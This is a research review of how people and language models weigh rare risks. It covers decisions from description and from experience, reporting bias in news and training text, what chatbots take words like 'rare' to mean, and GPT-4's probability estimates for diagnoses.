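A record of someone else's results lies between stated odds and first-hand experience. *Sample decisions with description and experience* (Klingebiel and Zhu, 2022) compared all three with 214 students and 299 online workers. One group sampled from the gambles, another read the records of those samples, and a third read the same frequencies presented as true odds. Everyone knew which payoffs were possible, but nobody had both stated odds and feedback.

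| What people had | Estimated γ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Stated odds | 0.78 | 0.63 to 1.13 |
| A written record of a sample | 0.94 | 0.75 to 1.34 |
| Their own sample | 1.22 | 0.97 to 1.64 |

The order is as expected, but the intervals overlap and all include 1. About a third of the gap in choices was between people who read odds and people who read records, and the rest was between people who read records and people who sampled.

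Klingebiel and Zhu explain the first part by how much a sample can prove. Suppose a gamble has paid $12 once in five tries, and the alternative is a sure $2. Someone who reads that the chance of winning is 20% knows that the gamble is better on average. Someone who has seen only the five tries doesn't, because the gamble is worse if the true chance is below 16.7%. If every possible chance was equally likely beforehand, the probability of this is

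1 − (5/6)⁶ − (5/6)⁵ = 0.26

People's choices followed this figure more closely when they had samples than when they had stated odds. Some apparent underweighting of rare events is therefore reasonable doubt about a small sample.

Their main analysis left out people who had never seen the rare outcome. This avoids comparing choices that involve no risk, but it also removes the people most like someone who has not yet experienced a disaster.

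### Serious hazards

de Palma, Abdellaoui and colleagues (2014), in *Beware of black swans*, a review by economists, psychologists and other researchers, discuss that case. They use "Black Swan effect", after the writer Nassim Taleb, for the complete neglect of a rare event. Besides small samples and selective memory, they point to mistaken models of the world. An analyst who assumes that financial returns follow a bell curve, for instance, will conclude that a crash is almost impossible, however much data the analyst has.

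They also consider how people take in the information. People who switch back and forth between two options while sampling tend to favour the one that wins more rounds, regardless of how much it wins or loses by. The layout of a description can have a similar effect. When people read that a 12-sided die pays $150 on a 1 or 2 and nothing otherwise, they choose as if they overweight the small chance. If the description is instead a table with a line for each of the 12 faces, ten of which pay nothing, they choose as if they underweight it, as people usually do when they learn from experience.

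People may neglect a rare disaster even when they know it is possible. De Palma and colleagues note that people who sample freely neglect rare outcomes less if they know all the possible payoffs, but that knowing the payoffs may not help people who get feedback after every choice. They cite Yechiam, Barron and Erev's 2005 study of personal experience and responses to rare terrorist attacks. If they are right, someone who knows that buses are sometimes bombed could still grow careless after months of uneventful rides.

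Weber (2006), in *Experience-based and description-based perceptions of long-term risk*, offers a similar explanation of why climate change caused so little alarm. Worry leads people to take precautions, but it depends heavily on recent personal experience, and most people had not recently experienced anything they recognised as a climate disaster. Weber cautions that more worry about global warming might reduce concern about other risks and may not be enough to make people act. However, inaction alone is weak evidence that people underweight the risk, because precautions against climate change are expensive and most of the benefits come later.

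### Why disasters can also come to mind too easily

In *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu start from the opposite observation, that terrorism and other improbable disasters influence people too much. They argue that giving such events extra weight is a sensible way to use limited time.

Suppose a person judges a risk by imagining a few possible outcomes and averaging how good or bad they are. If the person imagines each outcome as often as it really happens, a rare disaster will almost never come to mind. In one example, riding a motorcycle without a helmet carries a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster valued at −1 billion, and no other outcome matters much. The average value of a ride is about −1,000, so the person should refuse. But the person would have to imagine almost 700,000 rides to have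 even a 50% chance of thinking of the disaster.

It is better to imagine important outcomes more often and then correct for having done so. Lieder and colleagues show that the estimate varies least if the person imagines each outcome o at a rate proportional to

p(o) × |u(o) − E|

where p(o) is the outcome's probability, u(o) is its value and E is the average value of taking the risk. Each imagined outcome then counts in proportion to its probability divided by the rate at which the person imagines it. They call this utility-weighted sampling.

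If the only other outcome of the ride is a gain of 1, the formula gives about 1,000 for both outcomes, so the person should imagine the disaster half the time. Someone who imagines five rides this way has a 1 in 32 chance of never imagining the disaster, and otherwise correctly refuses the ride. If they imagined the outcomes at their true rates, five imagined rides would include the disaster about 0.0005% of the time.

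The correction is rough because the person imagines so few outcomes. If the disaster comes up in three of the five imagined outcomes, the person estimates the loss from the ride at 1,500. If it comes up in all five, the estimate rises to a billion. The person usually decides well but, on average, exaggerates the danger.

The theory also applies to memory. An event leaves a stronger trace the further its value is from what the person is used to, so a gambler might recall a single $1,000 win about as readily as 1,345 losses of $1. Lieder and colleagues also found that the more extreme people considered an event, the more they overestimated its frequency.

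People can both neglect and exaggerate rare disasters because a disaster has to be in someone's memory or imagination before it can come to mind too easily. Someone whose experience has been uneventful has no such memory, but one accident or vivid description could change that. The two lines of research also make different comparisons. Much of the memory evidence compares extreme events with equally frequent mild ones, while feedback experiments compare a rare event's influence with its probability. A crash could come to mind more often than an equally rare traffic jam and still have too little influence for its probability.

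Barron and Yechiam's students are harder to explain with this theory. They overestimated how often a loss they had seen many times occurred, as the theory predicts, yet they usually took the risk. Small stakes don't obviously explain this, because the formula predicts that people imagine each outcome of a two-outcome gamble half the time, whatever the stakes. The general idea doesn't resolve the conflict, but the details of the model may, since Lieder and colleagues report that it is competitive with the best models of choices from experience.

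### Just after a disaster

Laboratory evidence on what people do just after a rare loss is mixed. After such a loss, Barron and Yechiam's students thought another was less likely, but they also took the risk less often. Erev describes two studies in which 128 people chose 100 times between a sure 0 and a gamble with a rare, extreme outcome. People were most likely to take the gamble three rounds after a loss and least likely to take it 11 to 16 rounds after.

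Erev and Plonsky's explanation is that people look back for moments that resemble the present one. Imagine a gamble that pays 1 point 90% of the time and otherwise loses 10, for an average loss of 0.1 points. By round 64, someone whose last three results were all wins can draw on about 44 similar moments. If one of the three was a loss, they have fewer than five, and a sample that small has about a 60% chance of showing an average gain. So for a few rounds after a loss, the gamble tends to look good in people's most relevant memories.

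Nasioulas and colleagues found that people who had just won a 10% prize were less likely to gamble again, as if a second win had become less likely. After missing a 90% prize, they showed no detectable reaction. The odds in all these games were fixed, whereas a real disaster can be evidence that the risk was higher than people thought, and so a good reason to raise their estimates.

### Predictions for a trained model

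If language models respond as people do, we should see these errors:

| What the model has learned from | Stated probability of disaster | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions that include the odds | About right | Overweighting (γ below 1) |
| Descriptions without the odds | Overestimation, especially of extreme events | Too cautious |
| Feedback in which the disaster never occurs | Lower than before, but changing less than choices do | Underweighting |
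| Feedback that has just included a disaster | Overestimation, unless the odds are known and fixed | Too cautious, perhaps after a delay |

The prediction that rare events are underweighted after uneventful feedback has the most support, although most of the evidence comes from mild losses. The prediction about the period just after a disaster has the least support. If the model knows that the odds are fixed, following the human pattern would mean briefly lowering its estimate of the risk after a disaster.

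A forecast should sometimes change as new cases come in. Suppose a model starts with an estimate of 1% and weights it as if it came from one disaster in 100 earlier cases. After 100 more cases without a disaster, its estimate should fall to 1 in 200, or 0.5%. If the next case is a disaster, it should rise to 2 in 201, or about 1%. Only a larger fall or rise would resemble the human errors. If the risk was known to be exactly 1%, the estimate shouldn't change at all.

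### Where the analogy fails

People's choices shifted partly because they expected to feel curiosity or regret. Outcome training changes a model's parameters only after the outcomes are known, so there is no reason to expect it to cause the same shift. The people in these experiments also earned points for their choices, whereas outcome training usually rewards accurate probabilities. It might therefore correct the probabilities a model states without changing how it chooses.

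The order of events also matters less in training than it does for people. If a developer shuffles the training cases, the model has no moment "just after a disaster" to react to. A model that sees results one by one in a conversation is more like the people in the experiments.

The most important difference is that a model can learn from many hazards together, while a person usually learns about one at a time and may never see it happen. If a developer trains a model on 5,000 different cases, each with a 1% chance of disaster, about 50 will end in disaster. If the cases are independent and similar enough for the model to apply what it learns from one to another, it has no small-sample reason to neglect disasters.

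Pooling helps much less when the same cause would produce most of the disasters. Five thousand questions about whether particular banks will fail, all from one calm year, contain little more information about a financial crisis than a single question does. A model trained on them could neglect the risk of a crisis, as a person would after a calm year.

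## What text records about how often things happen

Before a developer trains a language model on how events turned out, the model learns from an enormous number of written cases. But writers chose those cases, and they write far more about some causes of death than others.

Suppose one hazard kills 1,000 people a year and gets 0.02 newspaper articles per death, while another kills 10 people a year and gets 5 articles per death. The first produces 20 articles and the second produces 50. The first kills 100 times as many people, but someone who estimated deaths by counting articles would think the second killed two and a half times as many as the first.

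A model that predicts these articles well has to learn the ratio of articles, not the ratio of deaths. Imagine that all 70 articles open with the same words, "Officials have confirmed another death from", and then name the hazard. If the model gives the second hazard a probability of q every time, its total log score is

50 ln(q) + 20 ln(1 − q)

which is highest when q = 50/70, or 71%. The average penalty is then 0.60 per article. A model that used the second hazard's true share of deaths, about 1%, would have an average penalty of 3.30, so pretraining would push its parameters away from that answer. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression*, argue that to understand language models we need to consider the problem developers trained them to solve. Here, the best solution to that problem is badly wrong about deaths.

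More text of the same kind doesn't help, because ten times as many articles would still split in the same ratio, 500 to 200. The errors people make because of small samples, by contrast, shrink as they draw more observations.

A model could correct the distortion if it had the coverage rates. The odds in the text are the true odds multiplied by the ratio of the two coverage rates, or 100 × (0.02/5) = 0.4. Dividing each number of articles by its coverage rate gives 20/0.02 = 1,000 deaths and 50/5 = 10 deaths. But the model would have to learn the rates from other text, such as official statistics or articles about media bias.

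### Deaths in the news

Real differences in coverage can be much larger than the 250-fold difference in this example. Gardiner and Allan's *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death* describes a study in which Calvin Isch searched 823,406 articles from major US news outlets for mentions of 14 risks. Between 1999 and 2020, there was one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease and 36 for every death from terrorism, so terrorism got about 11,600 times as much coverage per death.

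Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* makes a similar comparison for the United States in 2023, using 15 causes that accounted for 76% of all deaths. Ara's *What do we die of?* (2025) reports some of the figures. Heart disease caused 29% of the deaths and got 4.1% of the coverage in the New York Times, while terrorism caused less than 0.001% and got 18%. On Fox News, homicide made up 52% of the coverage. The death count covers only US deaths in 2023, but some of the terrorism articles were probably about attacks abroad or in earlier years. The comparison may therefore exaggerate the bias, although a model learns from the same mixture of articles.

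Fiction also distorts how often things happen. *Hollywood's misrepresentation of death* (2024) compared film deaths catalogued on a fan website with the ten leading causes of death in the United States. Films greatly over-represented suicide and, to a lesser degree, accidents.

By 1979, Combs and Slovic had found much the same in newspapers by comparing six months of two American papers from 1975 with mortality statistics. According to *Large scale analysis of violent death count in daily newspapers* (2020), the papers under-reported every form of disease and over-reported violent and catastrophic deaths. Seenthis' *Charting Death* quotes Combs and Slovic as saying that there were about three times as many articles about homicides as about all diseases, and that the homicide articles were more than twice as long. The quotation also says that diseases killed almost 1,000 times as many people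 as homicide, but the mortality figures that Combs and Slovic's own research group used put the ratio at about 92. Length matters because a model trains on every word. If articles about the second hazard in the example were twice as long, the 20 to 50 split would become 20 to 100.

### What people believe about causes of death

Lichtenstein, Slovic, Combs and colleagues (1978) tested whether people's beliefs have the same distortions. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, they told one group of students that car accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and asked them to estimate the deaths from 40 other causes. The researchers also counted the deaths that the local newspaper in Eugene, Oregon, reported over 184 days. Here are some of the results. The estimates are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few huge answers.

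| Cause | US deaths per year | Deaths in the newspaper | Students' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All disease | 1,740,450 | 111 | 80,779 |
| All accidents | 112,750 | 715 | 86,537 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 0 | 2,138 |
| Suicide | 24,600 | 29 | 6,675 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 278 | 8,441 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 1 | 769 |
| Lightning | 107 | 1 | 128 |
| Tornado | 90 | 36 | 688 |
| Botulism | 2 | 0 | 379 |

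The students overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones, with the changeover at about 800 deaths a year. Newspaper coverage can't explain all of this, since the newspaper reported no deaths from botulism and the students still overestimated them by a factor of about 190. The figure they were given probably contributed, since another group, who were told instead that electrocution killed 1,000 people a year, estimated only 88 botulism deaths. Random errors may also have contributed, because they tend to push low estimates up.

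The students also misjudged particular causes. Lightning killed slightly more people than tornadoes, but the students thought tornadoes killed five times as many. The newspaper had reported 36 deaths from tornadoes and only one from lightning. Across all the causes, the number of deaths reported in the newspaper correlated at 0.59 with how far the students' estimate was above or below their typical estimate for a cause of that frequency. None of the other measures that Lichtenstein and colleagues tried predicted these differences better, including how often people said they had heard about each cause in the media.

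People were much better at judging how common words are in text. When Lichtenstein and colleagues asked other students which of two words was more common in print and by how much, their answers correlated at 0.90 with the true ratios, compared with 0.69 for causes of death. The researchers suggest that people see far more words than deaths, and that the deaths they see are a biased sample. Telling people about these biases did not help them correct their answers.

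This experiment became a standard illustration of how the news distorts beliefs, but later data have not supported its main result. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalysed it along with later data from Germany and Switzerland. In all three countries, the media over-represented dramatic causes of death compared with undramatic ones, but people's estimates had the same bias only in the 1978 data. Those data were about eight times as likely if the bias existed as if it did not. The German and Swiss data were each between four and five times as likely if it did not exist.

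Pachur found that deaths among people's acquaintances predicted their estimates much better than media coverage did. Those deaths also matched the real ranking of causes of death more closely. People may discount what they see in the news and rely on what has happened to people they know. However, Pachur compared only how people ranked the causes, so a large overestimate of botulism deaths would not count as an error as long as botulism stayed near the bottom.

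If Pachur is right, the human evidence is less reassuring for language models, because people may resist the bias in the news by drawing on what they know of deaths among their acquaintances. A model trained on text has only written accounts of such deaths. Some people do write online about relatives who died of heart disease or diabetes, but they also choose which deaths to write about.

### Reporting bias in language models

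In 2013, Gordon and Van Durme described this problem for programs that learn about the world from text, and called it reporting bias. In one of their examples, motorcycle crashes may be more common than plane crashes, but news text mentions plane crashes far more. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2022) repeats this example.

Besides favoring what is newsworthy, people leave out what they expect readers to know. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) found that the phrase "green banana" is more than four times as common in Google's collection of books as "yellow banana". Writers rarely need to say that a banana is yellow, so a model that relied on these phrases would wrongly predict that most bananas are green.

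Early models picked up this bias. Shwartz and Choi repeated Gordon and Van Durme's experiments with language models in 2020 and found that the models overestimated rare events and actions, according to *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022). Paik and colleagues had people rate how often 521 common objects come in each of 11 colours, then tested models of up to about 1.5 billion parameters. The models' answers were closer to the frequencies in text than to the ratings.

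Researchers then disagreed about whether larger models would do better. Zhang and colleagues tested colour, shape, material, size and which objects appear together, and found that larger models did no better. They concluded that improvement would have to come from the data, and models that had also trained on images came closer to the real frequencies. Liu and colleagues tested much larger models on Paik and colleagues' colour ratings and found a large improvement. The table shows their results for three sizes of Google's PaLM model on objects with one typical colour, such as carrots. Each prompt included five examples.

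| Parameters | Correct typical colour | Correlation with people's ratings | Correlation with text counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 53% | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| 62 billion | 73% | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 540 billion | 81% | 0.63 | 0.57 |

Choosing the colour that appeared most often before the object's name in books gave the right answer 44% of the time. Both studies can be right because the models Zhang and colleagues compared were all small by Liu and colleagues' standards.

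Models that predict text better resemble the text counts less, possibly because the counts and the prompt involve different contexts. The counts cover only colours that come directly before an object's name, while the prompt said that "most" objects of that kind have a certain colour. Liu and colleagues suggest that large models may have learned what words like "most" imply. Someone who writes "most bananas are" is much more likely to continue with "yellow" than someone describing bananas in a shop is to mention that colour. A good predictor of text should reflect this difference, which a count of phrases doesn't capture.

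The same is true of hazards. After "police are investigating a death from", a good model should predict the causes of death that newspapers report. After "the leading cause of death in the United States is", it should predict heart disease, because that is what usually follows the phrase. Better prediction could therefore make a model's answers to direct questions more accurate while leaving its stories as full of murders as the news is.

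Removing the five examples from the prompt lowered the largest PaLM model's accuracy from 81% to 53%, with no change to its parameters. A poor answer to a single prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned nothing better from its training text.

Colours are an easier test than hazards, however, because a model only has to name the most common colour to get full marks. It could do that even if it estimated that one banana in three is blue. Judging a rare event requires distinguishing a probability of 1% from one of 0.01%.

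### Impossible events and unlikely ones

In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2023) tested whether models give a higher probability to the sentence that describes the more plausible event. They used 1,215 pairs of similar sentences and five models, released between 2018 and 2023, that had only been pretrained.

The models almost always assigned a higher probability to possible events than to impossible ones, such as a teacher buying a laptop versus a laptop buying a teacher. They were less consistent when both events were possible but one was unlikely, such as a nanny tutoring a boy versus a boy tutoring a nanny, though they still did clearly better than chance on such pairs.

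Reporting bias would produce this pattern. Hardly anyone writes about laptops buying people, but someone might write about a boy tutoring a nanny because it is unusual. The impossible sentences were also easier to spot because most of them gave an object a role that only a person or animal can fill. A model can learn that laptops don't buy things without learning how common events are.

The probability of a sentence also depends on its wording. Kauf and colleagues found that the models' preferences carried over well when the same sentences were put into the passive voice, but less well when words were replaced with synonyms. A sentence may therefore get a low probability because the event is implausible or just because the phrasing is unusual. The results also don't show how these models would have answered if asked how often boys tutor their nannies.

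*Cross-Care*, a 2024 benchmark, compares pretraining text about diseases with how common the diseases are. *Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) measured how strongly online text links particular diseases with race and gender, and compared the results with US prevalence and with biases that earlier researchers had found in GPT-4's medical answers. Such biases are a different problem from overestimating a rare disease, because a model could be right about how many people have a disease and wrong about who they are. The paper concludes that developers need ways to counteract biased training data, especially in healthcare, and notes that they rarely disclose their training data, which makes it hard to trace a model's errors to their source.

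### When the text contains the answer

Training text also includes official mortality statistics and actuarial tables, which give the chance of death at each age. These don't overrepresent dramatic deaths as newspapers do, but they have other errors. For example, Lichtenstein and colleagues thought the official records they used probably undercounted suicides.

A model that has learned the figure for tornado deaths from a table can repeat it no matter how many articles about tornadoes it was trained on. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, distinguish factual knowledge, such as the capital of England, from probabilistic knowledge of how things are distributed in the world. A published death rate is both. A model can recall it the way it would recall a capital city, in which case a correct answer doesn't show that the model can estimate other frequencies.

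Anyone repeating the 1978 experiment with a language model would need to allow for this. No such test seems to have been published, even though the list of causes is short and the true figures are public. A model would probably do much better than the students on a direct question about deaths from asthma or botulism. A better test would include hazards with no published death rate, or ask for rates in groups that no table covers. Researchers could also have the model write a few thousand short stories in which someone dies, then compare the causes of death with both the news and the statistics. If the model answered direct questions correctly but still filled its stories with murders, this would show it had learned both the statistics and the reporting bias.

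In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) used unpublished rates of this sort to test estimation more generally. They calculated 178 averages from three large datasets covering salaries, company finances and Americans' health. Some averages were for a whole dataset and may well be in training text. Most were for randomly chosen subgroups, such as adults with diabetes whose blood mercury is within a certain range, so a model was unlikely to have seen the answer. Models had to give a probability distribution for each average instead of a single number.

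The researchers then compared the middle of each distribution with an estimate from a few randomly drawn cases. They concluded that a model's estimate was worth about five cases. The figure is a rough average, as the results for one of the models, OpenAI's o4-mini, show:

| Random cases | Health: model closer | Salaries: model closer | Company finance: model closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 74% | 37% | 51% |
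| 10 | 60% | 22% | 51% |
| 20 | 47% | 13% | 49% |
| 30 | 38% | 9% | 51% |

The model's estimates were about as accurate as an average of 10 to 20 people for health, and an average of fewer than five jobs for salaries. For company finance, the model's estimate was closer to the true value than the sample average about half the time, regardless of the number of cases sampled, perhaps because a few companies raise so much money that even 30 cases give a poor average.

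The models' estimates were more useful when combined with real cases. Starting from a model's distribution and updating it with five cases gave a better answer than the five cases alone about 70% of the time in all three areas. But the models' confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy, so a user could not easily tell which estimates to trust. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

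It would be wrong to conclude that a model's estimate of a rare risk is also worth about five cases. Renda and colleagues did not choose their questions to be about rare events, and five cases are almost useless for estimating a small probability. If 1% of people have a condition, a random sample of five will include nobody who has it 95% of the time. The benchmark's method for estimating a proportion treats every possible value as equally likely beforehand, so after five people without the condition it gives

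(0 + 1)/(5 + 2) = 14%

A model that answered 10% would win this comparison even though it overestimated the risk tenfold. For rare events, the ratio of the estimate to the true frequency, which Lichtenstein and colleagues used, is more informative.

Reporting bias is therefore most likely to affect a model's stated probabilities when no published rate exists and the hazard is dramatic enough to attract coverage. For rare hazards that are not dramatic, the bias could instead make the estimates too low. The newspaper in Eugene reported no deaths from 19 of the 41 causes, including fireworks and whooping cough. A model that had to rely on such a source might give the hazard no weight, as a person might after sampling a gamble a few times and never seeing the rare outcome.

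### Probability phrases and the weighting curve

The frequencies in text affect what a model believes about events. According to decision by sampling, a theory Stewart, Chater and Brown proposed in 2006, the frequencies in language could also affect how people weight odds they have been told. In this theory, a person judges a probability by comparing it with other probabilities that come to mind, and the weight it gets is the share of those that are smaller. Stewart, Chater and Brown estimated which probabilities come to mind from how often probability phrases occur in language.

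An invented example shows how this could produce the human curve. Suppose people often talk about things being almost impossible or nearly certain, so that of 100 probabilities in someone's memory, 10 are below 1%, 20 are between 1% and 10%, 40 are between 10% and 90%, 20 are between 90% and 99%, and 10 are above 99%. A stated chance of 1% is larger than 10 of the 100, so it gets a weight of 10%. By the same rule, a 10% chance gets 30%, a 90% chance gets 70%, and a 99% chance gets 90%. The person gives small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little, even though they have understood every number correctly.

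A language model's training text in the same language would contain the same mixture of phrases. If the model also judged probabilities by comparing them with others, it should have a similar curve, even if that text included no examples of people overweighting rare events. Predicting text well doesn't require such comparisons, though. A model has to learn how often writers use "almost impossible", but it can still multiply a stated 1% by the prize when choosing between gambles.

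A model could produce a human-like curve by imitating people's choices, so finding one would not confirm decision by sampling. A stronger test would be to train two small models on texts that differ only in how often they mention middling probabilities such as "about even". The theory predicts that the model trained on more of these phrases would have a curve that is flatter near 0% and 100% and steeper in the middle. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

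## Medical probabilities and the word "rare"

Some probability words on drug labels have official numerical definitions. The European Commission recommends "rare" for side effects that affect between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 people, "uncommon" for up to 1 in 100 and "common" for up to 1 in 10. Anything less frequent than "rare" is "very rare", and anything more frequent than "common" is "very common". Researchers can ask a language model what "rare" means and check the answer against these definitions. They can also check a model's estimates for individual patients, because doctors have measured how common many diseases are among people of a given age and history.

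*Mining Real-World Big Data to Characterize Adverse Drug Reaction Quantitatively* estimated the frequency of 127,763 drug and side effect combinations and put 88% of them below 1 in 10,000. The estimates depend on reports to the US drug regulator, and many cases are never reported, so some of the true frequencies are probably higher.

### Ten words and four chatbots

For *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025) asked four chatbots in March 2025 what ten such words mean, phrasing the questions as a patient might. They sent each chatbot 800 questions, varying how serious the condition was and whether the patient sounded anxious.

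Most answers contained no number. ChatGPT-4o omitted one 94% of the time, Gemini 2.0 93%, Grok 2.0 76% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 31%. Anxious questions got longer answers, but fewer included a number. Yet most patients seem to want numbers. Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021) reviewed 33 studies in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* and found that majorities in 10 of 12 groups preferred numbers, alone or alongside words.

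Jackson and colleagues then instructed the chatbots to answer with a single probability. The table compares their answers to calmly worded questions about mild conditions with the official definitions and with the averages for ordinary people from the 2021 review.

| Word | European definition | Ordinary people | Average of four chatbots | Lowest and highest chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.01–0.1% | 10.0% | 4.2% | 1.6%, 6.0% |
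| Uncommon | 0.1–1% | 17.6% | 11.8% | 9.5%, 15.0% |
| Common | 1–10% | 58.7% | 36.2% | 16.5%, 65.5% |
| Very common | 10% or more | 60.1% | 64.8% | 41.8%, 80.0% |
| Unlikely | none | 17.7% | 19.2% | 18.0%, 20.5% |

Vanderbilt Health, where two of the researchers work, wrote in its news report on the study that "rare" meant up to 4% on average. But each chatbot gave a single figure, so 4.2% is a typical value rather than an upper limit. Officially, "rare" means at most 0.1%. If 100,000 people take a drug with a "rare" side effect, at most 100 of them should get it. Someone who relied on the chatbots would expect 4,200 cases, and the average person would expect 10,000.

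Jackson and colleagues concluded that the chatbots were closer to ordinary people than to the official guidance. For "rare", that depends on whether we compare differences or ratios. The chatbots' figure of 4.2% is slightly closer in percentage points to the official maximum of 0.1% than to the 10% that people give. But it is 42 times the official maximum, while people's figure is only about 2.4 times the chatbots'. The ratio is the better measure here, as it was for rare causes of death.

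The researchers had expected chatbots to share the everyday meanings because chatbots learn from text that people write, but plenty of text also gives the official meaning. *Insufficient correctness of package inserts for psychotropic drugs in Germany* found that almost all the leaflets it examined explain their frequency terms, including "rare", which means that a side effect may affect up to 1 in 1,000 people. A chatbot may have learned both meanings and used the everyday one because the question sounded like a patient's. Asking it what "rare" means on a European drug label would help to show whether it knows the official definition.

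In 33 of the 40 combinations of chatbot and word, the meaning the chatbot gave the word also changed significantly with the patient's anxiety or the severity of the condition. People's interpretations depend on severity too, though only modestly. In the 2021 review, "rare" meant 10% on average for a severe event and 14% for a mild one.

### Where the 10% comes from

Andreadis and colleagues calculated the 10% average for ordinary people by pooling seven studies. Individual answers ranged widely, from 0% to 80%.

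The number people give for "rare" may also depend on how researchers ask the question. In one study in the review, 262 breast cancer patients chose from a list of options from 1 in 100 down to 1 in 10,000. For "rare", 58% chose 1 in 10,000, a thousandth of the usual average. The review left this study out of the average because the women could not choose anything above 1 in 100. The women may have taken the list as a hint about which numbers were reasonable, but people who answer on a scale from 0% to 100% may do the same. On that scale, 10% looks small, and writing 0.05% takes a decimal point and two zeros.

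Giving "rare" a high number is also not the same as overestimating a risk. Someone who thinks the word means 10% can still know that a particular side effect affects 1 person in 1,000. Their reading of the word leads them to overestimate the risk only if the word is all they have to go on, as when a friend or a chatbot tells them that a side effect is rare and says nothing more.

### Estimates for particular patients

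An early test of whether a model overestimates the risks themselves used a survey of American clinicians. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021), 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants estimated the probability of a disease in five cases, before and after a test result. A panel of physicians worked out the correct ranges from published research. In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the same cases, running each one 100 times.

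The disease was unlikely in three of the cases. One patient was a 45-year-old woman with no symptoms or particular risk factors for breast cancer. Another was a 43-year-old woman with unusual chest pain, who might have had cardiac ischaemia (too little blood reaching the heart). The third was a 65-year-old man with bad-smelling urine but no pain or difficulty urinating.

| Disease | When | Correct range | GPT-4, median | Clinicians, median |
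|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | Before a mammogram | 0.2–0.3% | 1% | 5% |
| Breast cancer | After a negative mammogram | Below 0.05% | 0.2% | 5% |
| Cardiac ischaemia | Before a stress test | 1–4% | 3% | 10% |
| Cardiac ischaemia | After a negative stress test | 0.4–3% | 5% | 5% |
| Urinary tract infection | Before a urine culture | 0–1% | 26% | 20% |
| Urinary tract infection | After a negative culture | 0–0.1% | 5% | 5% |

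The clinicians' median was too high in all six rows, and GPT-4's was too high in five. The exception was cardiac ischaemia before the stress test, where GPT-4's 3% was right.

GPT-4's worst estimate, 26%, may come from a mistaken diagnosis. The question asked about an infection, but the patient had bacteria in the urine without symptoms, which does not count as one. Some clinicians noticed this. Rodman and colleagues think GPT-4 did not, and gave estimates for a patient who really had an infection. If so, the 26% is weak evidence of how the model handles small probabilities.

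GPT-4 also misjudged how much a positive test should change a probability. In published evidence, a positive stress test multiplies the odds of ischaemia by 2.0 to 2.7, so a probability of 3% should rise to between 6% and 8%. GPT-4's median answer was 69%, which would require a factor of about 72. For breast cancer, its answer of 8% after a positive mammogram was within the correct range of 3% to 9%, but only because two errors offset each other. Its starting estimate of 1% was too high, and it raised that estimate too little. A positive mammogram multiplies the odds by 13 to 33, so 1% should have risen to between 12% and 25%.

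GPT-4 could do this calculation when the question supplied all the numbers. The fifth case described a test for a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. The test is positive for everyone who has the disease and for 5% of people who don't. Among 1,000 people, it finds the one who is ill and wrongly flags about 50 others, so about 1 in 51 people with a positive result is ill, or 2%. GPT-4's median answer was 2%, while the clinicians' was 95%.

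### A smaller error with a worse median

GPT-4's median estimate for the urinary infection was 26%, further from the truth than the clinicians' 20%. Its average error was still smaller (26.2 points compared with 32.2) because the clinicians disagreed much more. The middle half of their answers ran from 10% to 50%, compared with 20% to 30% for GPT-4.

Suppose the true probability is 0.5% and five clinicians answer 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 80%. Their median is 20%, but the two highest answers pull the average error up to 32.5 percentage points. If five runs of the model give 20%, 24%, 26%, 30% and 33%, the median is higher, at 26%, but the average error is lower, at 26.1 points. When every answer is too high, the average error is the mean answer minus the true probability, and a few very high answers raise a mean much more than a median.

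The average error is the better guide for a patient who sees one randomly chosen clinician, while the median matters more if several clinicians pool their estimates. Running GPT-4 100 times mostly shows how consistent its answers are, so their narrow spread isn't evidence that it was right.

Measuring error in percentage points also makes GPT-4 look more accurate on rare diseases than it was. Its estimates of the chance of breast cancer before the mammogram were off by an average of 1.2 points, but their mean was about 1.4%, more than five times the true rate.

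### The probability of a word and the probability of a disease

All these results concern numbers that a chatbot wrote. Researchers can also look at the probabilities a model assigns to tokens. They might ask whether a patient has sepsis, offer "A" for yes and "B" for no, and read off the probability of "A". This is the probability that the text continues with "A", though it is easy to mistake for the model's estimate of the patient's risk. A model that has learned to complete "the risk of this side effect is" with "1%" may give that continuation a probability of 99%, even though the risk it states for the patient is 1%.

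*Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025) compared the two measurements in two open-weight models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B. It used records from 660 hospital patients, of whom 43% had sepsis, 16% an irregular heartbeat and 11% heart failure. Each prompt listed the patient's age, vital signs and laboratory results.

The token probabilities all fell between 32.3% and 33.7%, whatever the patient or disease. A constant answer of 33% would be 10 points too low for sepsis, 17 points too high for an irregular heartbeat and 22 points too high for heart failure. Mistral's calibration was off by an average of 7, 18 and 21 points, about what such a constant would produce. So the apparent overestimation of the less common diseases did not come from anything in the patients' records. Mistral did relatively well on sepsis only because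 sepsis happened to be common in this hospital sample.

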